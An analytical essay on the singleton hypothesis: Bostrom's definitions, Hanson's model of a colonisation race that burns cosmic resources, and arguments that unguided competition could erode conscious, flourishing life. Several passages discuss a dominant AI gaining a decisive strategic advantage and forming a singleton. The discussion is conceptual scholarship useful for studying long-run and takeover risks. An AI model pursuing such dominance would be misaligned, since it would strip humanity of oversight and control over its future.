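# Futures without a singleton: what a world with no single dominant power might be like, and how it compares with lock-in

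## What a singleton is, and what a world without one means

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In the late 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into discussions of humanity's distant future from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. He thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, a claim he calls the singleton hypothesis. The alternative is a future in which control stays divided, or becomes divided again, among several agencies that answer to no higher one. Writers on that alternative have asked what competition would produce, whether power would stay divided, and how anyone could govern a world with no highest authority. The answers depend a good deal on what counts as one agency, which isn't obvious.

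### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom was already using the idea of a singleton in November 1998, when he told an internet mailing list that he was still looking for a really good definition (Bostrom 1998). He thought the concept had more to do with global efficiency than with unity of mind, since a singleton could contain many independent minds, including human ones. The economist Robin Hanson had described a race to colonise space that burned up resources, and Bostrom thought such a race incompatible with the singleton hypothesis because it would be wasteful for the world as a whole. He left open which goal the world should pursue efficiently, but one possibility was to let humans and their successors pursue their own goals without coercion.

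The published definition, in Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), replaced efficiency with power. The top agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom adds that all singletons can solve global coordination problems. An arms race is the standard example, because every party would be better off if all held back, but none has reason to hold back alone.

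The 2005 definition is based on ability rather than efficiency, so an agency that could stop a wasteful race but doesn't can still be a singleton. So could a foolish world dictatorship that squandered most of what it ruled, though it fits badly with the 1998 remarks.

The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, has an entry on singletons, created by the user Pablo, that uses a looser definition. Under it, humanity need only "behave roughly like a coherent agent" to qualify. The two powers are a firmer test, because coherent behaviour might come about by luck and last ten years, with nobody able to keep it going.

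### Which world orders count

The clearest examples of a singleton are governments. According to Bostrom, a democratic world republic could be one, and so could a world dictatorship, because how the agency reaches its decisions makes no difference. But a world republic whose provinces kept their own nuclear arsenals might not be a singleton, since even with a parliament and a tax office it might be unable to stop a province from leaving. The United Nations is even further from being a singleton. Bostrom lists it with the League of Nations as the two most ambitious attempts so far at a limited world government, but it cannot tax anyone, and any of the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto action against itself.

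A dominant AI qualifies as a singleton if it is so powerful that no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. The most capable AI would not qualify if weaker rivals could do either by working together. A singleton AI might be hard to notice, because it could enforce only a few background conditions, such as basic security, and leave daily life alone.

A self-enforcing moral code is a less obvious case of a singleton, since nobody rules. Suppose the code tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted it, and can check well enough who else has, outsiders are worse off than followers and may join out of self-interest until the code is universal. Bostrom adds that the code must prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. A universal ban on murder would not be enough, because people who all obey it may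 still race one another to build weapons.

Bostrom also allows for a singleton without any enforcement. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, those values and everyone who held them would together form an "agency" in his broad sense. The word may not mean much when used this broadly, because a singleton is supposed to prevent threats to its supremacy and control its domain, and a population that merely agrees does neither until it acts on the agreement.

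He does not discuss a stable alliance, which is the case nearest to existing politics, but his tests settle most such cases. If each member keeps its own forces and may leave, the members remain the highest agencies and the alliance is an arrangement among them, however long it lasts. If a joint body makes the decisions and can enforce them against any member, there is one agency. Palladium's *god hates singletons* (2023) includes an alliance of this second kind among the assumptions behind forecasts of a single dominant power. On those assumptions, a group of agents able to cooperate far more precisely than humans can might assemble into a "super-agent", which the essay classes as a singleton. Plenty of alliances would fall between these two kinds. If no member had ever tried to leave, outsiders could not tell which kind it was, and perhaps the members could not either.

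Bostrom expressly says that a world government on Earth is not a singleton if there are independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach. This presumably follows from the two powers, since a reasonably strong colony might become a threat that Earth could not prevent, and Earth could neither tax the colony nor allocate its territory. Colonies under the same authority do not rule out a singleton, because they are part of its domain. Civilisations too far apart to affect each other could each have a singleton, so the universe might contain many.

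Read literally, Bostrom's exclusion means that a government of Earth would not be a singleton if there were also an independent colony of two hundred unarmed people, even though the colony would threaten nobody. This is presumably because a singleton must be a single agency, and two agencies count as two if neither answers to the other, whatever their sizes. But such a world is hardly multipolar either, because the government could take over the colony whenever it liked. The definitions leave a few cases like this unclassified, which seems to matter little.

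### Variety under one authority

Bostrom writes that a singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democratic state does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide its aims. A superintelligent singleton might even increase diversity on purpose if that served its ends. A good singleton might maintain different societies side by side as a safeguard, so that people in a stagnating region could move elsewhere or copy better examples.

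A varied world may therefore not be a multipolar one. A thousand societies could have different laws, religions and kinds of mind and still live under a singleton, if someone could stop any of them from arming against the rest. Conversely, a dozen states with the same language and constitution still make a multipolar world if each wants to come first and none can overrule the others. Their likeness is not the convergence of values that Bostrom had in mind, because "my country first" is a different goal in each country.

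Some members of Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* disagreed about how little a singleton could control and still be one (Grace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*). A commenter writing as diegocaleiro proposed a specialist singleton that could only counter abrupt evolutionary change, which would be enough to protect happiness and consciousness from ruthlessly efficient competitors. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that a singleton so limited would not be very important, and that he was not sure what it would mean. Another commenter, Sebastian Hagen, distinguished holding power from using it, since a singleton has and keeps ultimate power in society but may interfere very little.

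Hagen's version is closest to Bostrom's text, and it also shows what is wrong with the specialist. To block a kind of change everywhere, an agency would need to be stronger than everyone who stood to gain from that change. An agency that strong could do many other things, even if it never did.

### Multipolar worlds and decisive advantage

A multipolar world has several independent powers, none of which can control the rest. The powers may be states, firms, alliances, AI systems or groups of any of these. *Superintelligence 17*, a later post in the same reading group, describes Bostrom's "multipolar scenario" more broadly, as a situation where no single agent takes over the world. Taken literally, that would include a world in which everyone had died, so the definition needs to require several powers.

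The post also explains why such worlds need their own kind of study. To predict what a singleton will do, one mainly needs to know what it values. With several powers, one also needs to know how they will interact, and the outcome may be one that none of them wanted.

The usual account of how a world with many powers becomes a singleton relies on a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The advantage is relative to the opposition. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. The entry adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since domination may require safety from existing and future attacks. A state that can ruin every other state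 but would be ruined in return does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a still stricter standard, requiring effective countermeasures against all possible moves by one's opponents. Hardly any historical power would meet it. Even under the ordinary definition, the examples are disputable. In the comments on Grace's post, Joshua Fox offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others answered that the Spaniards had help from epidemics and large numbers of local rebels. Fox also suggested that the United States might have dominated the world if it had used its first atom bombs on Soviet cities. Lumifer doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

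The American example, if one accepts it, also shows that a power can hold a decisive lead without becoming a singleton, since the United States did not try to take over the world. A singleton can form by agreement, without such a lead, as the moral code and the tightly bound alliance would. A multipolar world may not stay multipolar. *Scenarios and branch points* describes one in which international treaties halt the growth of AI systems before any gains a decisive advantage, but it does not rule out a singleton later, after a shift in the balance of power.

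### Lock-in and path-dependence

Lock-in happens when a feature of civilisation, such as its values or institutions, becomes fixed for a very long time and is very unlikely to be reversed. The feature may be good or bad, and people may have chosen it or arrived at it by accident.

Path-dependence, the lasting influence of earlier events on later outcomes, is weaker and very common. For example, which side of the road a country drives on depends on decisions that its inhabitants have mostly forgotten. Such arrangements persist because they are hard to change, but a society that wants the change badly enough can make it, as Sweden did when it switched sides in 1967.

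Much of what people fear about the coming decades lies between the two. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), on the decisions that very rapid AI progress would force on humanity, includes the concern that early choices about the longer-run future "might be unreflective but hard to reverse". A choice can be more or less hard to reverse. To call it lock-in, we need a reason to think that even later generations, with more knowledge and better tools, will not find a way to reverse it.

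### The label "post-singleton"

"Post-singleton future" is a convenient label for a long-run future in which no single agency holds decisive control. Bostrom writes of "multipolar scenarios" in *Superintelligence*. He doesn't use "post-singleton future" in *What is a Singleton?* or in his 1998 message, nor, it seems, in any of his other books and papers. The 1998 message does mention "post-singularity paths", which sounds similar but refers to the courses history might take after the singularity, the expected upheaval when machines become more intelligent than people. Those paths could include a singleton.

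The label covers both worlds where power stays divided and no singleton ever forms, and worlds where a singleton forms and later breaks up. Nearly all the literature concerns the first kind, even though the prefix "post-" more naturally suggests a break-up.

The neglect of break-up is understandable, because Bostrom's definition comes close to excluding it by requiring that a singleton be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a post on the blog Technically Exists, questions whether any agency could have that power. It defines an inevitable threat as one that eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, though the agency may be able to delay it for a finite time. If every possible agency faces such a threat, nothing strictly satisfies Bostrom's definition.

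On a milder reading, which seems better, a singleton can defeat the rivals and rebels it actually faces for as long as it has the power to do so. Bostrom claims only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", provided that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. On this reading, a singleton might still break up, either because it loses its hold over distant colonies or because its members vote to dissolve it. Bostrom observes that wider use of cryptography could make some centralised singletons harder to form, and the same tools might weaken an existing one.

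A world that had broken apart in this way would differ from one that was never united, because its new powers would inherit the singleton's laws, habits and values. Some of these might be very hard to change, even with no central authority left to defend them. A singleton, on the other hand, might let its citizens revise its laws in every generation. Whether a civilisation's values and institutions are fixed or open is therefore a separate question from whether there is one power or many.

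## From 1998: the race for space resources and the first case for a singleton

The early case for a singleton drew on Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which presents an economic model of what settlers would do in space if nobody could restrain them. The cosmic commons are the unowned matter, energy and space beyond Earth, and settlers "burn" them by using them up just to get further ahead. Hanson mainly wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, but he thought the model might also describe our own descendants. He announced the paper on an internet mailing list on 17 March 1998. Hanson (1999) reported that the journal *Icarus* had asked him to revise and resubmit it, and in 2008 he still cited it as a working paper.

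### Why the frontier burns its resources

In the model, useful resources lie at "oases", such as stars, with nearly empty space between them. A "seed", meaning a probe able to found a colony, lands at a free oasis and grows there. The colony later launches a new generation of seeds toward oases further out. Nobody can own an oasis before landing on it, and the first seed to land keeps it.

Colonists choose which oases to settle, how long to stay, how far and how fast to send their seeds, and how "hard" to make them, meaning how well protected against dangers such as dust and cosmic rays. Every choice involves a tradeoff. A colony that stays longer can make more seeds, but they leave later. Fast or hard seeds take more resources to make, and seeds sent a long way are more likely to be lost.

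Hanson combines these choices in one number, G, the number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver safely to the next region:

G = R(s) / (C(v, h) × A(x, v, h))

R(s) is the amount of resources the colony has left after a stay of length s, once it has built a launching facility. C is the amount needed for one more seed with speed v and hardness h, so R divided by C is the number of seeds the colony can launch. A is the number it must launch for one, on average, to survive a journey of distance x. If a colony can launch 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives, G is 2.

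At the front of the expansion almost every oasis ahead is free, so G is also the number of new colonies that each colony founds. Hanson shows that G settles at exactly 1 there, even though the settlers have empty space to fill. Suppose every colony at the front sent out 1,000 seeds and founded two more. A colony that left a little sooner, with 500 seeds, would still found one and would be ahead of the rest. If its descendants did the same, they would eventually be the front. Nobody can overtake the front this way only if its colonists already move at the highest average speed they can keep up without dying out. In symbols, they maximise x/T subject to G ≥ 1, where T is the whole time from one landing to the next, including the stay.

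A typical frontier colony spends its resources on seeds, all but one of which will fail, and it has a strong incentive to make them tougher. Suppose one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a journey, and the danger is the same all along the route. Halving the danger improves the odds to one in a million, and halving it again improves them to one in a thousand. A colony would therefore be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources on a seed twice as tough.

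The colonists are in a hurry, but they don't leave while their oasis is still growing at full speed. As an invented example, suppose that a colony's resources double every ten years, that one seed takes 1,024 times the resources the colony began with, and that half the seeds fail in each light year of travel. After 200 years the colony can launch about a thousand seeds, enough for one to survive ten light years. After 400 years it can launch about a billion, enough for one to survive thirty. Staying twice as long gets a descendant three times as far, so they do better to wait until growth slows. Hanson concluded that colonists with frontier values would not leave our solar system until economic growth here had begun to slow, contrary to the historical trend.

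Most lineages eventually have bad luck and fall behind the front, where a seed's target may already be taken. To work out what colonists there would do, Hanson values each landing by the later landings it makes possible. Later generations stay longer at each oasis, send out more seeds from it, settle for poorer oases and put more resources into finding out which ones are free. If they keep their ancestors' values, they keep chasing the front instead of building anything lasting. Hanson compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

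Astronomical observations have done little to test this. Hanson cites a survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars in which local matter intercepted less than one percent of each star's light, so any civilisation there leaves most of its star's light unused. Colonists who took the quickest resources and rushed on would explain that, but he admits that a lack of any colonists would too. He lists signs that might distinguish the two explanations, including a distant wall of frontier activity and the wreckage of failed seeds. As of 1998, astronomers had neither found these signs nor ruled them out.

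### What the result depends on

For selection to operate, Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or mutate, that colonies are free to act on those values, and that the expansion continues for many generations before it meets another expansion. Technology must also be shared and no longer improving, because otherwise an inventive latecomer could overtake the colonists at the front.

A race for unowned land on Earth can do some good, because the first to arrive build roads and wells that later settlers use. A race for space may bring few such benefits. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008), a chapter about life a million years from now, assumes that early seeds do little to find or clear safer paths for later ones, and that neighbouring oases gain little from developing their resources together. Without those benefits to offset what is lost by hurrying, the race is much more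 clearly a waste.

The assumption of many generations may be the most doubtful. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, traces Hanson's result to short settlement distances, which mean many generations and so give selection plenty of time to act. It also describes an alternative with long journeys and few generations. In *Eternity in six hours*, on spreading between galaxies, each launch site also sends probes to far more destinations than earlier proposals usually did. Hanson's 2008 chapter excludes such long journeys by assuming that no seed can travel a million light years, less than half the distance to the Andromeda galaxy, quickly and reliably in a single voyage.

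Even with long voyages, rivals could still race each other from the same starting point, and *Space races* acknowledges that this internal competition might change the strategies in its model. But the racers would be acting on the values they had when they left home. In Hanson's model, the values at the front are whatever many generations of racing have produced, which is much more worrying if one cares how the resources are used.

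Hanson also changed his account of what remains behind the colonization front. In 1998 he had expected stragglers to leave their oases as soon as they could. In 2008 he pointed out that a lineage could stay competitive for a long time while occasionally diverting a tiny fraction of its resources to colonists who stayed put. A few such colonists could fill a whole region once the front had passed. He assumes that holding a settled oasis takes far fewer resources than seizing it, so whoever stayed first could repel invaders indefinitely, though long-distance weapons might still destroy the oasis.

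On this account, colonists don't use up all the shared resources. Each region's future would depend for a very long time on the rather arbitrary habits of the first colonists to stay there. That would be close to lock-in, but without a singleton. Hanson expects local selection to favour some kinds of settler eventually, so the arrangement might not be permanent.

He estimated at least a 5 percent chance that his whole package of assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants. He called the chapter both his best guess and a baseline for comparison with other scenarios. The model is rather weak as a forecast of what must happen without a singleton, but stronger as a warning that such a race could happen even if nobody who set out wanted one.

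### Property rights and slower expansion

Hanson's colonists race because they cannot claim an oasis in advance. In March 1998 the cryptographer Wei Dai asked Hanson on the mailing list how the model would change if they could. Dai suggested that with perfect property rights, the colonists could divide up space before leaving home, and each could settle its share as it liked. Hanson (1998) replied on 23 March that he had not modelled this. He could predict behaviour from selection alone if there were no property rights, but with them it would depend on what the colonists valued.

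Such rights would be hard to enforce. Without rights, the expansion goes as fast as it can, so any effective system of rights must slow it down. An offender who slips ahead then moves faster than everyone who keeps the rules, and the resources needed to catch the offender grow roughly exponentially with the lead. Dai thought that nearby colonists could police the rules by attacking the descendants of offenders wherever they met them. Hanson answered that the colonists would have to treat every seed as an offender unless it could prove its ancestry, and that offenders who stayed in front might not care.

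Dai also imagined colonists with a common ancestor holding large stretches of the front, so that violations would occur only at the borders between stretches. Hanson thought that each region would still fear falling behind its neighbours. Dai suggested that this pressure might also apply only at the borders and leave the interiors fairly untouched. Hanson (27 March 1998) doubted that they would stay untouched for long, but said one would have to work out a model to know. His 2008 chapter moves some way towards Dai's view. It describes "threads" of cooperating colonists who exclude outsiders and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. The threads still compete, and the better performers gradually take over more of the front.

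Colonists who go slowly while others don't end up with much less. Hanson allows for later, slower waves of colonists, living on oases that grow too slowly to attract the first wave. But volume increases with the cube of distance, so a wave moving at 79 percent of the first wave's speed reaches only about half as much space, and gets only what the first wave left there.

Colonisation could be slow if something made every colonist go slowly. Hanson imagines a strong central government that keeps all colonists close to one standard personality for a million years. If that personality preferred slow colonisation, they would avoid the race. Each colonist would have to work hard to prevent deviation among its neighbours, its descendants and its own future selves. This would require a thorough lock-in of values, or at least of the ones that affect how people settle space. A less intrusive authority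 might succeed by controlling only launches, but it would have to control all of them.

A singleton would also have to form and act early enough to prevent the race. While the economy near Earth is still growing fast, later and better-equipped expeditions can overrun anyone who leaves without permission. Once growth and innovation slow down, the centre loses that advantage, and the speed of light makes colonists harder to influence the farther they travel. After enough fast-moving colonists with different aims have got away, Hanson writes, "the competition genie would be out of the bottle".

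### The 1998 post and global efficiency

In his mailing-list post of 22 November, Bostrom (1998) tied the idea of a singleton to global efficiency and used Hanson's race as his example of what a singleton would rule out.

Bostrom thought such distant matters were worth considering because several futures might be possible after the singularity, and human choices beforehand might decide which one came about. He reported that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky believed instead that this period could take care of itself.

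A correspondent named Peter suggested that "noncoercive world government" was the right name for what Bostrom wanted, and that it sounded odd because such a government was so hard to achieve. Bostrom gave the example of uploads, people whose minds run on computers. A singleton could make it physically impossible for them to injure or rob one another, or to stop others from joining communities they liked. Hanson thought Bostrom was describing what economists call Pareto optimality, a condition in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off.

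By that standard, the race is wasteful if every colonist would prefer a slower expansion that all of them kept to. This is plausible for settlers who set out with ordinary human wants, but less clear for their remote descendants at the front, who after long selection may want little except to be there. How much a singleton would save also depends on its goal. One that wanted the fastest possible expansion would burn many of the same resources, although it could at least avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis.

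### Four problems a singleton could solve

By 2005 the race for space resources was one of four problems in Bostrom's case for a singleton, along with arms races, extreme inequality and harmful evolution. He thought all four might be unsolvable in a world with many independent agencies at the top.

Arms races are costly even when they don't end in war, and future ones might end in extinction. Bostrom was particularly concerned about weapons based on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. But rivals have sometimes limited an arms race without a higher authority over them. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and they did. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew. A singleton could have stopped either side from leaving, so its main advantage over a treaty is that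 it could make the limits permanent.

Bostrom writes that Hanson's model predicts the burning of the commons "in the absence of a singleton". This goes somewhat beyond the model, because the prediction also depends on the short hops, the shared technology and the varied colonists. But if those assumptions hold, the space race gives a better argument for a singleton than arms races do. Two powers with missiles can inspect each other and retaliate, but even with a treaty, a power can do very little about a rival's seeds that left a century ago at half the speed of light.

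In his argument from inequality, Bostrom fears that one state, elite group or individual might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take an enormous share of resources. He notes that the winner might then form a singleton. So he is largely worried about the wrong singleton forming, and his remedy is to create a fairer one beforehand. The best time to do this is presumably while no one is sure of winning, because a party that already expects to dominate has less reason to accept equal terms.

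Bostrom's list ends with evolutionary paths that lead to a terrible future, which a singleton could avoid by changing which traits allow agents to survive and multiply. The claim that unguided competition would lead to such a future needs a separate argument, which he made in another paper.

None of this shows that a singleton would use its abilities well. Bostrom says singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and recommends only the good kind.

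### What could go wrong with one

Bostrom compares a singleton to putting all one's eggs in one basket, because if it turns bad, the whole civilisation does. He lists several outside pressures that can limit the damage from a failing state in a divided world, and a bad singleton would face none of them. Competitors may overtake the failing state, invade it or intervene. Its people may emigrate, as East Germans did in such numbers that their government built a wall to keep them in. Technology and science from elsewhere may gradually reach it, and more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution.

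In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom argues that competition between countries has limited stagnation. When a country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. A singleton would have no outside competitor, and a bad one would have little reason to keep the varied societies that might partly make up for that lack.

These correctives are less dependable than they appear in the list. Invasion can replace a bad government with a worse one, and people can emigrate only if another country lets them in. More importantly, competition favours whatever helps a society to win. In recent history that has often been wealth and science, so badly governed societies have often lost out. At Hanson's frontier it is speed, and a society that stopped to look after its members would fall behind. Bostrom counts competition among both the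 benefits that a singleton would lose and the dangers that it would remove. He can reasonably do both, but whether the loss outweighs the gain depends on what competition favours at the time.

Another disadvantage of a singleton is its extra layers of administration. Bostrom leaves open whether this would outweigh the benefits of coordination, since that depends on the singleton's structure and technology and on how serious the coordination problems are. He warns against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid and prone to expand as a large human bureaucracy.

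Creating a singleton could be dangerous, especially if one nation or group tried to do it by force while its opponents were still powerful. The attempt might start the war that a singleton was meant to prevent. Bostrom adds that trying to stop one from forming could also be harmful and risky. This seems right, and it means that someone can consistently believe a world state would be excellent once established and still oppose every available way of establishing it.

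### The growth of political units

Bostrom thinks the singleton hypothesis is more likely true than not, but he calls it an open question and doesn't give a probability or say how much weight each of his reasons carries. New technologies might help a singleton to form or give one agency a decisive lead. Public support might grow as the need for coordination became more obvious, and a catastrophe could speed this up. There is also a historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and then to regional alliances and international bodies. If the trend continues, it ends in a singleton. Bostrom repeats the argument in 2009, listing the European Union among the latest steps, and cites Robert Wright's book *Nonzero* (1999) both times.

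Ten thousand years ago, people lived in a very large number of small independent groups. Now about two hundred states govern nearly all the inhabited land. It is unclear whether this trend will lead to a single state.

An obvious objection is that empires break up, as the Roman, Mongol, Spanish, British and Soviet ones did. At its height, around 1920, the British Empire covered about a quarter of the world's land, and no state has governed as much since. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. Some of the new members were existing states, but many were colonies or parts of larger states that became independent.

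In Bostrom's defence, a long trend can survive many reversals. Much larger states existed after the Roman Empire fell. Slow communication also held old empires back, since an order from Rome could take weeks to reach a distant province, and better technology might remove that limit. This defence fits antiquity better than the last hundred years, when communication improved enormously but the number of states rose. Radio and cheap printing helped governments reach their subjects, but also helped those subjects organise against distant governments.

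The new states have been joining larger bodies, but this may not mean the trend has resumed, because the last steps in Bostrom's sequence differ in kind from the earlier ones. A kingdom that absorbed a city-state could usually compel it to obey. The European Union cannot keep a member that wants to go, as Britain showed by leaving in 2020, and the United Nations is weaker still. Integration of this sort might continue for centuries, adding treaties and joint agencies every decade, without ever producing an agency that could overrule its members.

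States also tend to resist whichever of them seems about to dominate. Scholars of international relations call this balancing. Coalitions defeated Napoleon, and Germany twice in the twentieth century. But balancing sometimes fails, so it can't be relied on to stop the number of great powers from falling to one. Qin had conquered its six main rivals in China by 221 BC, partly because they failed to hold together against it, and Rome overcame the other Mediterranean powers in much the same way. A large enough technological lead could also make everyone else's combined strength irrelevant. However, nuclear weapons now allow a fairly small state to make conquering it ruinous for the attacker.

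A further objection is that many political units grew because they had enemies. Rulers raised taxes and armies to fight their neighbours, and small states united for protection, as the thirteen American colonies did during their war with Britain. Humanity as a whole has no neighbour to fight, so the step from several powers to one would lack the pressure behind many of the earlier steps. Bostrom would presumably answer that a common danger can replace a common enemy. He points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. These cases show that a catastrophe can produce new institutions, but two of the worst wars in history did not persuade the great powers to accept an authority above themselves.

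The trend is therefore decent evidence that people will cooperate on a larger scale as technology allows, but weak evidence that they will end up under one authority. Bostrom's view that a singleton is "more likely than not" must depend mainly on his other reasons, especially the possibility of a decisive technological lead.

It also matters when the process finishes. All the political growth in Bostrom's sequence took place on one planet, where a government could eventually send an army anywhere it wanted. If Hanson is right about distance and the speed of light, no government could send an army after fast colonists once they were far enough away. The trend might continue on Earth until a world state existed, but by then the most ambitious colonists could be out of its reach.

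## From 2004: what competition selects for when nobody controls it

Bostrom's claim that unguided evolution could lead to a terrible future rests on *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), in which he considers what might become of our descendants if nobody controls the competition among them. Even without war or malice, everyone's search for ways to get more work done might lead to a world without anything we would value. Bostrom presents this as a possibility rather than a forecast, and argues that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent it.

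He uses the term "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek for flourishing, for agents that keep consciousness and activities valued for their own sake, even when this makes them less competitive. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. In future, agents that lack consciousness, or that do nothing for its own sake, may be more competitive than eudaemonic agents.
2. If nobody prevents it, some such agents will arise.
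3. They will then displace the eudaemonic agents, unless someone changes what makes an agent competitive.
4. A power that makes this change only in its own territory will fall behind the others.
5. So only a singleton can dependably prevent the displacement.

Most of the replies accept that such agents could arise, but deny that they would have to win.

### Two ways to lose what matters

Evolution has led from bacteria to creatures that write music, but this is weaker evidence that evolution brings progress than it seems. On planets where evolution never produced anyone who could look back on it, nobody is there to notice the failure. Even a real trend towards richer minds might have depended on conditions that new technology will remove.

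In the first of Bostrom's two scenarios, the "mindless outsourcers" are uploads who can modify their own minds piece by piece. An upload who is slow at arithmetic might buy that service from a specialist program, then do the same for planning, languages and judgement of character, because modules that work in a standard format could be cheaper and better than the idiosyncratic structures of a human brain. Each purchase makes the upload more productive, and competitors who refuse lose business. If the parts that uploads replace include whatever makes a mind conscious, the final economy might be enormously complex and intelligent but contain no conscious beings.

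Whether this could happen depends on what consciousness is, which nobody knows. If any system that integrates information well enough is conscious, an efficient economy might be full of consciousness. Bostrom's argument requires only that the cheapest way to do the work might be unconscious, which is hard to rule out.

In Bostrom's other scenario, "all work and no fun", the workers stay conscious but no longer joke, dance, fall in love or play games. These activities presumably helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but in a different economy, intense and repetitive labour might help more. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper on how far competition might decide the future, Guive Assadi points out that selection for good digital workers could produce more joy in the work or more fear of doing it badly. The scenario therefore leaves open whether such a world would contain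 more happiness or more suffering than ours.

Some pastimes might survive because they take a lot of effort or resources. People show off their health, wealth and intelligence with wit, music and lavish parties, much as a peacock does with its tail, and future agents may also want signals that are hard to fake. Bostrom considers this possibility but doesn't find it very reassuring. Agents might hire auditors or inspect each other's code instead, and extravagant displays need not be ones we would value.

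Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, illustrates a similar worry with "Spiegelman's monster", a shortened form of viral RNA that evolved in a laboratory. In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA from a virus into a solution with the enzyme that copies it, and repeatedly moved a sample into fresh solution. The strands no longer needed the genes for infecting bacteria, and shorter strands copied faster, so after 74 transfers they had lost more than four fifths of their length. Sotala fears that as technology loosens the constraints on our bodies and minds, people will be tempted to shed whatever those constraints had made necessary, and that those who do will outcompete those who refuse.

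The comparison fits the outsourcers well, since they can also drop a function once something outside them supplies it. It is less reliable as a prediction, because strands of RNA could not see what was happening to them or agree to stop.

### Why the present is a poor guide

Bostrom argues that leisure and art could be common even if they are a handicap, because present humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium. Our desires evolved in conditions that have since changed, and selection has not had time to adjust them. Most people in rich countries could raise more children than they do, and hardly any men donate sperm as often as clinics would let them. If conditions stayed the same long enough, selection would presumably favour people who wanted more descendants, provided they passed the desire on.

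Selection would be slow among creatures that take decades to grow up, and technology would probably change the conditions before it had much effect. But an upload that could copy itself in an hour might have thousands of descendants by the end of the day, so small differences in what uploads wanted would soon matter a great deal.

Assadi uses a broader idea than Bostrom's, the "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". Such a future could be good or bad, but it has to result from competition that nobody set up on purpose, so a society that deliberately uses markets and elections is not an example.

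Assadi's historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew, and they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers migrated, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced, and Assadi thinks most people would have rejected the change if they had been able to choose. This is good evidence that competition can impose a worse way of life on nearly everyone, but weaker evidence that the loss would be permanent, because farming eventually led to societies much richer and healthier than any band of hunter-gatherers.

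Assadi suggests two ways in which the effects could last. If technology eventually stopped improving, whatever was advantageous at that point might stay advantageous, with no later revolution to displace it. Competition might also change what agents want. Even if they then stopped competing and chose their future freely, they would choose it with values that competition had shaped.

There are plenty of signs that people today can ignore competitive pressure. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it would probably help their economies. But he doubts that this freedom will last. Incomes per person can't grow forever on a fixed stock of resources, and population growth might then use up the surplus. Rapid technological change also lets inefficient practices survive. Generals can make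 the mistake of preparing for the last war only because the next one is different. If wars stopped changing, armies that fought them badly would eventually disappear.

### Extinction and loss of share

Bostrom points out that "outcompeted" can mean either that a group dies out or that it keeps growing while its share of the total falls towards zero.

Suppose eudaemonic agents begin with 99 percent of the world's wealth, which grows by 2 percent a year. Their rivals begin with 1 percent and grow by 3 percent. The eudaemonic share after *t* years is:

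share = 99 × 1.02^t / (99 × 1.02^t + 1.03^t)

| Years | Eudaemonic share | Eudaemonic wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 100 | 97% | 7 times |
| 300 | 84% | 380 times |
| 500 | 43% | 20,000 times |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 400 million times |

The rivals overtake the eudaemonic agents after about 470 years, although nobody has stolen anything and the eudaemonic agents are far richer than before. Someone who only wants art, friendship and conscious life to continue might be satisfied with the last row, but anyone who wants most of the universe's resources to support such lives would count it as a disaster, because the rest of civilisation is more than a hundred times larger than the eudaemonic part and may contain nothing of value.

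Bostrom doubts that secure property and free trade would save the eudaemonic agents from extinction by letting them live on their investments. There are three good reasons to share his doubt.

The growth has to stop at some point. Suppose that in the example the world's total wealth stops growing after 500 years, but the rivals keep the same relative advantage. Any wealth they gain after that must come from the eudaemonic agents, who would have less than they started with by about year 1,570.

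Property rights also need someone to enforce them. A group that owns 0.6 percent of everything relies on the owners of the other 99.4 percent to respect its claims, or on courts that those owners may control. The majority might find it convenient to keep the rules, as large states usually leave Luxembourg alone. That gives the eudaemonic agents a reason to expect good treatment for a while, but they would need it indefinitely.

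Even owners whose property is perfectly secure can choose to sell it. The outsourcing uploads give up their minds through a series of voluntary purchases, and in a market they would be paid to continue. If a few eudaemonic agents accepted such offers every year, the group could disappear without anyone breaking a contract. Those who owned little and lived by their work would be least free to refuse.

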